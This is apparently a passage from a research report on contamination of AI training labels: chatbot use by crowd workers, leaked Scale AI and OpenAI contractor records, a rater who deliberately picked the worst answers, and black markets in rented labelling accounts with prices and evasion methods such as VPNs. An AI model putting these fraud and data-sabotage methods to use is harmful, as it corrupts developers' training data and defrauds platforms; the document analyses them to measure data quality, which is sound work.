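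Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, tested whether workers' reluctance to admit AI use explains such low figures. In July 2026 they surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. About 500 were asked directly, and 11.3% of them said they had at some point used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. The others took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Each person saw two lists of statements and reported only how many on each were true. The team added the statement about AI use to one of the lists at random, and the resulting rise in the average count estimates the share of people for whom it was true. The estimate was 14.2%, which was not significantly different from the 11.3% found by asking directly.

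Anonymous surveys may still undercount AI use if workers forget it or don't think of what they did as using AI. The same team examined chat histories donated by 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68% had used it on at least one Prolific study. About 63% of surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, and nobody else had, the true share among surveyed workers would be 43%, or three to four times what they reported. The comparison is rough, because the donors were experienced workers with many opportunities to use AI and had already told Prolific that they used ChatGPT. Still, it suggests that self-reports are better treated as a lower bound.

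### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Studies that recorded behaviour in 2025 found much less AI use on Prolific than the 2023 summarisation task had. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if a participant copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. These rules flagged four of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. With so few people flagged on Prolific, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Across the three versions of the survey that ran on Prolific, none of the 150 participants admitted using AI.

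In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger sample. They analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025, looking for people who had pasted text or pressed too few keys to have typed their answers, then compared the keystrokes with the answers by hand. About 9% had submitted work consistent with AI help or other outsourcing, despite measures to deter it. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest and were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. In Xu and Malkin's study, 41% of Mechanical Turk participants came from closely related internet addresses. Either pattern could come from one person running several accounts, although people in one household or office would produce it too.

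Sehgal and colleagues measured ChatGPT use more directly, from the chats themselves. They matched the donated ChatGPT histories to the same workers' Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Where a worker had messaged ChatGPT during a task, an OpenAI model judged whether the reply had answered or materially contributed to any part of it. The model judged that it had in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% of the total, and agreed with a human coder on 88 of 100 sampled tasks. It can't have missed much ChatGPT use in these records, since workers had messaged ChatGPT for any reason during only 1.8% of submissions.

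The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and the rate among everyone else was 0.4%. Sehgal and colleagues found no increase over the three years. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) reports a marked rise in AI-generated answers after 2022 across seven surveys. The two findings are compatible because Sehgal and colleagues' records begin just after ChatGPT's release, so they couldn't show the initial jump.

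Sehgal and colleagues' 1% is a share of all submissions, including many that probably gave workers little reason to open a chatbot, while Asher and colleagues' 9% is a share of people in studies that required writing. The 1% also leaves out other chatbots, which about three-quarters of the donors used more than once a month. But the sample consisted entirely of regular ChatGPT users, which should push the estimate up. Other chatbots could explain the whole gap only if workers used them eight times as much as ChatGPT, which seems unlikely.

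Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for unassisted ones. In 60 cases, the worker's chat showed that the study had prohibited AI, and the researchers paid for all 60.

These studies concern people who consult a chatbot. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), Rilla and colleagues distinguish such partial use from full delegation, where an AI agent completes a study with little or no human involvement. The evidence on full delegation conflicts. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which Prolific funded, Gordon and colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. They think simple scripted bots produced most of the flagged responses. Sean Westwood, a political scientist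 who had shown that AI agents could get into online surveys, told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that outsiders could not verify the result because Prolific had not released its detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports much higher figures, with between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failing its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person.

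### What researchers have noticed

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Most worked in natural language processing or nearby fields, and many were early in their careers. A hundred of them had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, including 58 who did so to evaluate model outputs and 38 who did so to train models. These researchers therefore have experience with work similar to what AI developers buy.

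Forty-four of the hundred researchers surveyed had observed AI use in their data. Because this figure counts anyone who had ever noticed it, it is weak evidence of how many answers were affected. The figure rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who had probably run more studies where they could have noticed it. Researchers who already saw AI use as a problem may also have been more likely to respond.

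Their evidence was mostly indirect. Of the 44, 28 cited an AI-like writing style and 28 cited unusually fast completion. Only five had used detection software, and nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Fast completion is a doubtful sign of AI use. In the Prolific summarisation study, workers who admitted using AI finished about 22% faster, but Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference in Xu and Malkin's study was not statistically significant.

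Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, usually warnings or attention checks. When they found suspect answers, 25 excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them without any special treatment. Seventeen rejected the submissions, 17 blocked the workers, and 13 took no action against anyone.

Opinions on whether AI use matters depended on the purpose of the study. Of 120 researchers who discussed when AI use was acceptable, 14 said never. Sixty-one would accept it for some purposes, such as correcting grammar or answering factual questions, and 40 would accept it in research on AI use itself. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend strict limits for studies of attitudes, behaviour or personal experience, and more freedom for tasks that require facts anyone could look up.

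That distinction works for preference labels, which are supposed to record a person's own judgment, but less well for answer keys. Answer keys contain facts, but if contributors copied them from a chatbot, they can still favour that chatbot.

### How far the figures apply to AI training labels

None of these studies sampled a data vendor's workforce, and most of the high estimates come from writing tasks. Summarising a medical abstract is close to a worst case, because it is laborious for a person but a chatbot can do it easily after a single paste. Choosing the better of two responses takes one click, while getting a chatbot's opinion requires copying the prompt and both responses into it. A contributor who only wanted to save effort could click at random instead.

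In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly 67% of the time, compared with 91% for the other participants. All three chatbots that the researchers tried got it right, so many of the suspected users probably used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. If contributors to a preference dataset did the same, a chatbot would write their justifications and their labels would be noise.

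Workers also use AI for tasks other than writing. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of the AI-assisted submissions, or about 0.5% of all submissions, involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Of the AI-assisted submissions, 55% involved a subjective response such as a preference or an evaluation. Workers were also more likely to use AI on longer and better-paid tasks. Comparing two long technical answers for an expert's fee takes longer and pays more than a typical survey, so 1% is probably too low for that kind of work.

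Vetting could raise or lower the rate of undisclosed AI use. A contributor who relies on one vendor for a living has more to lose from a ban than someone who takes occasional surveys, but a person who does similar tasks all day at piece rates has more reason to set up a routine for pasting them into a chatbot. Requiring a good record is weak protection, since Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98% on both platforms and still flagged 84% of their Mechanical Turk participants. Researchers approve nearly all AI-assisted work, so using AI does little to damage a worker's record. Contractors' own accounts and leaked vendor records are more direct evidence about the RLHF and evaluation workforce than any of these studies.

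The result of the earlier arithmetic depends heavily on which estimate is used. The table shows how many independent people forty contributors would be equivalent to if each measured rate were the share of tasks on which they paste from the same chatbot, although some of the studies counted people rather than tasks.

| Source | Measured rate | Forty contributors are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, all Prolific submissions | 1% | 39.8 |
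| Asher and colleagues, Prolific | 9% | 30 |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Prolific summaries | 33% | 7.6 |
| Xu and Malkin, Mechanical Turk | 84% | 1.4 |

At 1%, the loss of independence is negligible, and copying would be too rare to reverse even a one-point gap between the two models in the earlier answer-key example, which took about 3%. At 9%, copying could reverse a one-point gap but not a four-point one, and only if the copied answers came from one of the models under test. These averages could mislead in a small project, because a few people do most of the copying. If AI use were as concentrated in a team of forty as Sehgal and colleagues found, two people would produce nearly two-thirds of the AI-assisted work, and the items they labelled would be much less reliable than the average suggests.

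## Leaked records and contractor testimony from AI data vendors

Data vendors work under strict confidentiality, so most of what outsiders know about their contributors' misconduct comes from internal documents leaked to reporters and from contractors who spoke anonymously. Of the two most detailed reports, one covers Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024, and the other covers contractors on OpenAI projects in 2026. Unlike the studies of Mechanical Turk and Prolific, both reports describe people whose job was to train or rate commercial AI models.

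### Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme

Bulba Experts was a Scale AI programme for training Google's AI systems, and its contributors were supposedly authorities in relevant fields. In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents it had obtained about the programme. Between March 2023 and April 2024, according to Landymore's summary in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Inc.'s reporter, Sam Blum, wrote that the contributors were unqualified and that the Google model was Gemini, according to Techmeme's *Internal docs*.

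Spam in this sense can include carelessness and honest mistakes as well as fraud, so a count of spam would overstate fraud. The published findings include no overall count of either.

Any reviewer who reads gibberish will recognise it, but spotting a mistake in fluent AI-written reasoning may take someone who knows the subject. AI-written work therefore probably made up a larger share of the spam that passed review than of the spam submitted.

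Former workers told Inc. that contributors were hardly vetted. One contributor said the work often required advanced degrees that many of the people doing it lacked. A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified that contributors had them, and that contributors often weren't native English speakers.

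This testimony shows that unqualified people could get this work, but not how many of them lied. If Scale never asked contributors about their degrees, they made no false claim, and any misrepresentation to Google was Scale's. Researchers have run separate experiments to test how readily people lie to qualify for a task.

The former workers said many spammers were still paid because there were too few staff to catch them all. Some of those Scale caught returned by using a VPN to disguise their location. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a newsletter article, describes labellers who teach each other in WhatsApp groups to have AI models do the work, hide their location behind proxy servers, and keep several accounts in case they lose one.

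The queue manager also recalled that Scale's Allocations team, which assigned contributors to projects, once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, where they spammed every task. This is one person's recollection, and the number of honest contributors on the team is unknown, but it suggests that bad work could come in bursts. Buying several labels for each item gives very little protection when most of the people available for a task are spamming, even if average quality over the year looks tolerable.

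Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos and guidelines, it called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such bans shut out honest workers, and determined spammers can get round them with a VPN or one of the traded accounts described in AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Scale also advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT.

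A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery to customers. The spokesperson thereby acknowledged that there was spam to remove, so the dispute is about how much of it reached customers. The queue manager's account of overstretched reviewers suggests that some did. The payments don't show how much, because Scale could have paid for work that it later withheld.

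Even with safeguards, the amount of spam that reaches customers depends on how much is submitted and how much reviewers catch. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of submissions are spam and reviewers remove 90% of the spam and nothing else. About 2.4% of what the customer receives would be spam. If reviewers caught only half, the figure would be about 11%. Scale has published neither the share of submissions that were spam nor the share of spam it caught, so its denial and the workers' testimony could both be largely true.

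Landymore wonders whether leftover spam could help explain the poor quality of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. The published findings contain no evidence for this, and the summaries could also go wrong for other reasons, such as errors in the web pages they draw on.

### Contractors removed from OpenAI projects

On 22 September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). The report relied on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors.

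A week earlier, 404 Media had described OpenAI's Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the replies. Among other things, they check that the replies don't flatter the user too much or make ChatGPT seem human. A contractor who used a chatbot for this work would be relying on a model to catch faults it might share. Cox does not say whether any of the dismissals were on Project Lily.

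Two of the three contractors said that people had lost their places for using AI. One said this happened "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. One contractor admitted using AI and showed 404 Media an apparent termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The admission is strong evidence that the practice occurs, since the contractor had no obvious reason to invent it.

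The testimony is much weaker evidence of how common the practice is. In a group of 5,000, "tons" could reasonably mean 50 people (1%) or 500 (10%). Estimates of AI use on Prolific in 2025 and 2026 cover roughly the same range, from negligible to enough to change close rankings. The number of people caught also omits anyone who used AI unnoticed, includes anyone wrongly accused, and doesn't show how many labels each person submitted.

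One of the documents explains how reviewers, who are also contractors, should look for AI use. They may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because the document calls such tools unreliable. This is the opposite of Scale's earlier advice to its Bulba supervisors. Reviewers also may not use AI in their own work, including Grammarly and AI translation. They must judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of relying on a single clue.

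Reviewers look for signs of AI use including repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots, such as heavy use of the em dash, and very fast completion. They must not tell contractors why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. As a result, a contractor who is wrongly accused has no specific evidence to answer.

Cox gives no figures on how often these judgments are right. One contractor said that people often post examples in Slack channels to ask whether they are AI-written, and that colleagues usually say yes. But people post examples that already look suspicious, and a colleague's opinion doesn't confirm where the text came from. Fast completion is also a doubtful sign, given Xu and Malkin's results.

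Most of the signs also depend on written text. If a contractor lets a chatbot choose the better response but writes the explanation unaided, speed is the only sign on the list that remains. Dismissals are therefore better evidence of AI-written critiques than of AI-chosen ratings, though developers train reward models on the ratings.

The rules are strict enough that a dismissal doesn't necessarily mean the ratings were faked. If the ban on Grammarly applies to ordinary contractors as well as to reviewers, some of the people dismissed for breaking the rules may have used AI only to tidy their prose and still done the ratings themselves.

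Two of the contractors who spoke to 404 Media worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. The statement supports the contractors' claim that people lose work for using AI, but it includes no numbers.

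Mercor also didn't say whether it withdraws the labels a dismissed contractor has already submitted. If someone completes 500 tasks before a reviewer becomes suspicious, the labels from those tasks remain in place after the dismissal unless the vendor or the developer removes them. To remove them, the vendor or developer would need a record of who produced each label and would have to decide whether to discard all of that person's work or only the suspicious items.

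OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Cox's article as quoted in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* also retells Cox's account. Neither adds an independent source for the dismissals, so the wide coverage doesn't strengthen the evidence.

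Cox links the dismissals to model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text get progressively worse. International Business Times notes that his report doesn't prove this has happened to OpenAI's systems. Model collapse is also a closer fit for AI-written example answers and critiques, which can add generated text to the training data, than for preference labels, where the danger is that a chatbot's preferences replace a person's.

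### A contractor who chose the worst answers

A fourth contractor, who had helped train models for various AI companies, told 404 Media that they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They felt guilty about doing this kind of work and said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse".

Deliberately choosing the worst answer is sabotage, even though the contractor collects the same fee as everyone else. The contractor's random choices are harder to classify because they look like carelessness and differ only in motive. Cox mentions no documents that support this account, and one volunteer's account can't show how common sabotage is.

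The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating responses too. Simple arithmetic largely supports this. Suppose 73% of honest raters prefer response A, and one rater in 300 forms an honest opinion but submits the reverse. A's share then falls from 73% to about 72.8%.

| Share of raters | Choose at random: A's share | Choose at random: score gap | Reverse their choice: A's share | Reverse their choice: score gap |
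|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.99 | 73% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 70.7% | 0.88 | 68.4% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 61.5% | 0.47 | 50% | 0 |

The score gaps are for a reward model that fits these shares exactly. A reversed choice moves A's share twice as far as a random one, but half of all raters would still have to reverse their choices to erase the preference for A. The calculation assumes that saboteurs are spread evenly across the items. If each item has only one label, only labels on similar comparisons can offset a saboteur's choice.

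Reviewers looking for signs of AI use would miss this contractor, who may not have used AI at all. The contractor picked the worst response only sometimes, which makes it easier to keep a passable record. Someone who always picked it would do badly on gold questions and disagree with other raters whenever one response was clearly better.

### What other records and statements add

Other Scale documents listed contractors suspected of "cheating" and recorded mistaken bans. They were among 85 documents, thousands of pages in all, that Business Insider reviewed in 2025 and that anyone with the link could open, as TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports. Because of the mistaken bans, a fraud estimate based on Scale's count of banned accounts would include some honest people. Outsiders could also edit some of the files, which is a reason for caution about details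 that no other source confirms.

Scale had acknowledged the general problem before the Inc. report. Fast Company Middle East's *How Scale became the go-to company for AI training*, written in late 2024, says Scale had taken steps against people who lied about their identities or used chatbots to write responses on Outlier, its main platform for this work. The article does not say how many such people Scale had found.

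Scale AI's job advertisement for a *Product Manager, Trust & Safety*, which was online in May 2026, describes a network of more than 500,000 contributors in over 100 countries. It lists account farming, task manipulation, quality gaming, payment fraud and collusion among the ways people abuse the platform. Payment fraud may cost Scale money without affecting any labels, but the other four could all put bad labels into a dataset.

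The advertisement says that Scale's anti-fraud work is "not a mature function" and that the company built it "reactively over time in response to specific fraud incidents". This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's confident reply to Inc. about safeguards, although the advertisement concerns the whole platform two years after the Bulba documents end. A recruiter might exaggerate the challenge to attract an experienced candidate, but a vendor has little reason to invent fraud on a page its customers can read.

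The new manager's duties would include building long-term ways to measure fraud rates and false positive rates, which suggests that Scale AI may not have had dependable figures in 2026. If so, even a complete leak of its files might not reveal how common fraud was. The company also asks for someone who can reduce fraud without slowing recruitment unnecessarily, a trade-off any vendor faces when a client needs a large workforce quickly.

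A client's instructions can also lead contractors to rate answers outside their expertise. In December 2024 Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described a change in the rules for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that evaluated Gemini's answers. The previous guidelines let raters skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new ones required them to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field.

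Raters who followed this instruction committed no fraud, because Google had asked for their ratings and the note disclosed their lack of expertise. But if the notes were separated from the ratings, the dataset would look much like one whose contributors had falsely claimed to be experts. An auditor who found physics answers rated by people without physics training would need to check the project's instructions before accusing anyone.

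### Whether the labels reached a released model

The published records from Scale and the OpenAI projects cover only what contributors submitted and how reviewers tried to catch fraud. In these reports, no developer says that it found fraudulent labels in its data or discarded them. To show that such labels changed a released model, someone would have to trace them through the vendor's review and the developer's filters into a training run, then compare the resulting model with one trained without them.

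Of these companies, Google came closest to explaining what happens to the ratings. It told Engadget that GlobalLogic's ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems are working. If so, bad ratings would distort Google's evaluation of Gemini rather than train the model directly. They could still affect the model indirectly if Google used the measurements to choose between versions. Google's reply doesn't cover Bulba Experts, whose purpose was training.

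Customers' decisions to leave Scale don't supply the missing evidence either. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale days after Meta invested billions of dollars in the company and hired its founder. OpenAI said it needed more specialised data. Google's split from Scale also followed the Meta deal, and reluctance to rely on a supplier so close to a competitor would explain both departures without any fraud.

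Several sources said that researchers in Meta's TBD Labs unit also considered Scale's data low quality and preferred two other vendors, Surge and Mercor, according to Villpress' *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI*. The low quality could simply reflect Scale's original business, which used a large, low-cost workforce for simple labelling, whereas newer models need specialists. Switching vendors wouldn't necessarily have avoided AI-assisted submissions, because two of the contractors in Cox's report on the OpenAI dismissals worked for Mercor.

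## Investigations of sold accounts and multi-account operators

After a vendor bans a contributor, that person can keep working through an account in someone else's name. Traders on Facebook and WhatsApp offer accounts with Scale AI's Outlier platform and its competitors for sale or rent. Reporters have described this market in some detail, but they have not reported what share of a platform's accounts has been sold or rented.

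### Two aliases

Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers carried out the most detailed investigation as reporting fellows at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems. They began with a Facebook post whose author promised more than $1,000 a week, shared a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard and advertised a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members called "Remotask Accounts". The man who ran the group had a Kenyan phone number and claimed to hold verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. The reporters found no sign that Remotasks, Scale's older labelling site, was involved with the group.

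The reporters joined the group as "Bartolome", with a Spanish phone number. A man calling himself Felix soon got in touch. He wanted someone in Spain to help him open an Outlier account, which he would use himself or possibly sell. Felix began the registration with Bartolome's details while hiding his own location. The Spanish phone received a text message, and Outlier's verification system prompted Bartolome for photo ID, at which point the reporters stopped. Felix told them that he got ten such accounts ready for work every day.

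Bartolome then tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan offered one for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. Bartolome paid the $70, then another $30 when Rehan asked for it for extra software. When Rehan asked for a further $50, Bartolome refused. He had lost $100 and had no account. Another member of the group invited him to join a credit card fraud against a Spanish hypermarket chain.

In a second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who advertised on Facebook for people to work on Outlier accounts in return for 40% of the earnings. One man offered to sell him access to an Indian account for $25. The other six who replied were in Kenya. Victor said he had worked on a Canadian account the week before and that its owner gave him 50%. Jonathan said he had worked on an Italian one. Mugo said he managed a team of workers but had no accounts left for them, because Outlier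 had "blocked my 40 accounts".

### What the reporters saw and what they were told

The reporters saw the adverts and a stranger starting to open an Outlier account in another person's name. They didn't find out whether that account would have passed the ID check, and they never watched anyone submit a label from a borrowed account. The evidence that workers do this is what the Kenyan workers said and the images they sent. Jonathan's images included dates, project names and the Italian IP address he worked through. These details are harder to invent than an unsupported claim, though he could have got them from another worker.

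Felix's claim to open ten accounts a day is weaker. He had reason to impress a possible partner, and he was spending time on private messages to obtain a single account. If he was telling the truth and Outlier blocked none of the accounts, he would have opened about 3,650 in a year. That is 0.7% of the 500,000 contributors that Scale's 2026 job advertisement mentions, so one such operator would matter little, but a dozen would hold nearly 9%. The size of the WhatsApp group doesn't show how many such operators there are, because some members may be swindlers or may never have bought anything, while others may hold many accounts each.

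Mugo's claim is a little more believable, because telling a possible client that Outlier kept catching him was unlikely to help him make a sale. But he also called himself a project lead at Remotasks, which AlgorithmWatch thought unlikely because Remotasks had shut down in Kenya in March 2024. If the 40 accounts did exist, Outlier eventually caught them. Nobody outside Outlier knows how many labels the accounts had supplied by then, or whether the company withdrew those labels.

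AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work themselves. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, and that it monitors behaviour in real time, investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them where necessary. Detecting rented accounts depends on the monitoring, since the owner has already passed the identity check. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said that the company had begun banning far more people and was investigating the Facebook rings, which fits Mugo's complaint.

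### Why a foreign account has a price

Outlier bases contributors' pay on what is customary in their country. Anyone using an account registered in a rich country earns that country's rate, and someone who buys such an account is paying for the difference in rates.

In a companion article, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a British contributor said he started at $15 an hour. At that rate, a Kenyan who worked on the British account for 40% of the pay would get $6 an hour, and the owner would get $9 for doing nothing. If the Kenyan could otherwise earn $2 an hour, the middle of the Remotasks range in Kenya in 2023, he would triple his pay. He would gain from any share above 13%, so the two would have a lot of room to bargain. The 40% was the reporters' offer, not an observed price, but Victor called it "not bad".

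Buying an account outright appears even more profitable. A buyer who kept all the pay would gain $13 an hour and recover the $70 price in less than six hours, or in about two at the $35 an hour that Rehan promised. But anyone who really had such an account could make more by hiring someone to work on it than by selling it for $70, so the price alone was a reason for suspicion.

Buying an account could still be a reasonable gamble. The British contributor did about 36 hours of paid work in three months, which would be worth an extra $468 to the Kenyan buyer. If four out of five sellers were swindlers, a $70 purchase would still return $94 on average. The trade can therefore continue even if most sellers are swindlers, and the number of adverts is a poor guide to the number of working accounts.

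Unpaid time narrows the gap. One Outlier worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that their real rate, counting unpaid work such as training and meetings, was about $4 an hour, and a worker in the United States put theirs below $5. Forty per cent of $5 is $2, which is no better than the Kenyan rate assumed above. Renting probably makes sense mainly on well-paid projects, or for experienced workers who can finish the unpaid parts quickly.

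The alternatives can pay very little, though. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) puts average pay for data work in Brazil below $2 an hour. *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya using WhatsApp* (The Decoder) reports that some Kenyans who label video for Chinese companies earn as little as $5.42 for a shift of up to 12 hours. An Outlier contributor in India earned $20 to $30 for about 15 hours of comparing pairs of model answers, but the company then suspended the account for an alleged breach of policy and paid nothing. Few people want to buy Indian accounts, even at $25.

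Account fraud can be more lucrative in expert work. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys. A hidden worker who received only a tenth of it would earn $40 an hour, but would have to fake legal expertise as well as a name.

A labelling account costs far more than getting a fake account through a site's verification step, presumably because it comes with an identity document, a country and a way of getting paid. In a University of Cambridge index of verification costs, the cheapest sites averaged 8 cents. Prices are higher in neighbouring markets for work accounts. The consumer site Comparitech found an average asking price of more than $1,300 for accounts on Upwork, a general freelance marketplace, where most buyers seemed to want to get round the approval process or regional restrictions.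 Fortune (2025) reported that renting a courier's Uber Eats account cost as little as $65.

| Account | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fake account on the cheapest sites | $0.08 on average | University of Cambridge |
| Indian Outlier account | $25 asked | AlgorithmWatch |
| Uber Eats account, rented | from $65 asked | Fortune |
| "EU" Outlier account | $70, rising to $150; never delivered | AlgorithmWatch |
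| Upwork account | over $1,300 asked on average | Comparitech |

Most of these are asking prices, and sellers may settle for less.

Irregular work gives people a reason to hold more than one account. Outlier contributors described long waits for tasks, and Victor said his Canadian account had no tasks that week. Someone with five accounts is less likely to be idle than someone with one, so a person can become a sybil operator just to keep busy, without wanting to outvote other raters.

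### Rented, shared, pooled and stolen accounts

All of these accounts give false information about who is working, but they make labels less independent only when one person uses more than one account to label the same item.

| Arrangement | What the platform gets wrong | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Rented account | The worker's name and often country | None, unless one worker uses several accounts |
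| Shared family account | How many people use the account, and who did each task | None between accounts |
| Team behind many accounts | Who is working, and perhaps how many people there are | Lost if people run several accounts each or share answers |
| Stolen identity | The worker's name, which belongs to someone who never agreed | None, unless one worker uses several identities |

A rented account usually has one worker, and five rented accounts with five different workers still supply five people's opinions. If a man in Nairobi uses a Toronto account, the false location matters when a project needs local knowledge, such as whether an answer sounds natural to a Canadian. It matters much less for mathematics problems, which Jonathan said he worked on.

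Suppose a mother who is right 90% of the time splits the work on her account equally with her son, who is right 70% of the time. The platform measures the account as one contributor who is right 80% of the time, so it trusts her labels too little and his too much. The account still casts only one vote on each item.

Mugo mentioned a "team" and 40 accounts but didn't say how many people were on the team. An auditor would need that number because it limits how many independent opinions the buyer gets. If 40 people each ran one account and worked separately, the result would be little different from 40 rented accounts. If eight people ran five accounts each, the buyer would get at most eight opinions, and fewer if the manager handed out answers.

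A team can also damage the data when each comparison gets only one label and there are no other labelers to outvote. For instance, its manager might teach everyone to prefer the longer response because reviewers rarely object to that choice.

Someone who rents an account needs a willing owner, who takes a share of the earnings and can end the arrangement. An identity thief needs only documents, so one person can more easily build up many accounts, and the people named on them may not know the accounts exist. But a single account under a stolen name is no worse for the labels than a single rented one.

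### Other investigations of the trade

Business Insider's *AI training is booming*, published in 2025, found at least 100 Facebook groups illicitly selling access to AI training accounts, some of them fake. After the reporters raised the matter with Meta, it removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. Two news organisations have found the same trade, so there is little doubt that it exists. But the number of Facebook groups, like the WhatsApp group's 1,000 members, only indicates how widely accounts are advertised, and doesn't measure how many labels come from sold accounts.

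Ride-hailing and delivery platforms have a similar problem. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* covers a trade in Uber driver accounts across 80 Facebook groups, of which Facebook had removed nine by April 2025. Uber said it bans account holders it catches sharing their accounts. Labelling differs in that one person can work through five accounts' queues in a day, especially with a chatbot's help, whereas a driver can drive only one car at a time.

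Some account sharing happens outside organised crime. A specialist in gig work told AlgorithmWatch that couriers sometimes lend their accounts for free to friends who have no right to work. Another expert said that people in South America may sell a valuable account to pay off a debt.

Fieldwork on online labour supports the idea that accounts and people don't match one to one, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at data vendors. In a piece on Kenyan ghost-writers, the research institute ODI rejects the assumption that each account on a platform such as Upwork has a single user. The Oxford Internet Institute interviewed 152 people and surveyed 456 for a broader report on the risks and rewards of online gig work in six countries, including Kenya and the Philippines. A similar survey of data workers could estimate how common account sharing is. People who share accounts have good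 reason to deny it when asked directly, so the survey might use the list method that Sehgal and colleagues used to ask about AI, though that method is imprecise and would need a larger sample.

### Suspected North Korean operatives at Mercor

In April 2026, multiple sources told Forbes that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of having worked for the company, using stolen credentials to get past its identity checks (*Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration*, 2026). The headline presents the infiltration as fact, but the claim is a suspicion, though one held by staff who were well placed to notice suspicious accounts. The claim also doesn't include how many operatives were suspected, which makes the scale hard to judge at a company that had recruited about 50,000 experts.

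North Korean workers have done this elsewhere, which makes the suspicion plausible but is not evidence about Mercor. HR Dive reports that in one American case, US-based helpers and their partners abroad used the identities of more than 80 US citizens to get IT jobs at over 100 companies between 2021 and October 2024. Two of the helpers were sentenced to 108 and 92 months in prison. According to the security company Pindrop, agencies from 11 countries warned on 31 July 2026 that North Korean IT workers were also using false identities to get work through online contracting platforms.

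The scheme depends on dividing up the work. An investigator quoted by Fortune (2026) described specialists who write the CVs, others who sit the interviews, and others who do the job. According to the 11-country warning, stand-ins may even turn up in person. A vendor that interviews an impressive programmer therefore can't be sure that the same person will do the labelling.

Even if the suspicion is correct, the labels weren't necessarily bad. An operative who wants a steady income has good reason to do competent work, and a skilled programmer under a false name could rate code well. The labels would also be independent, unless one person was working under several names. Sanctions and access to confidential projects would be the more obvious concerns. Label quality would suffer if the operatives lacked the expertise they claimed, ran many accounts or relied on chatbots, but the suspicion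 reported by Forbes doesn't cover any of these.

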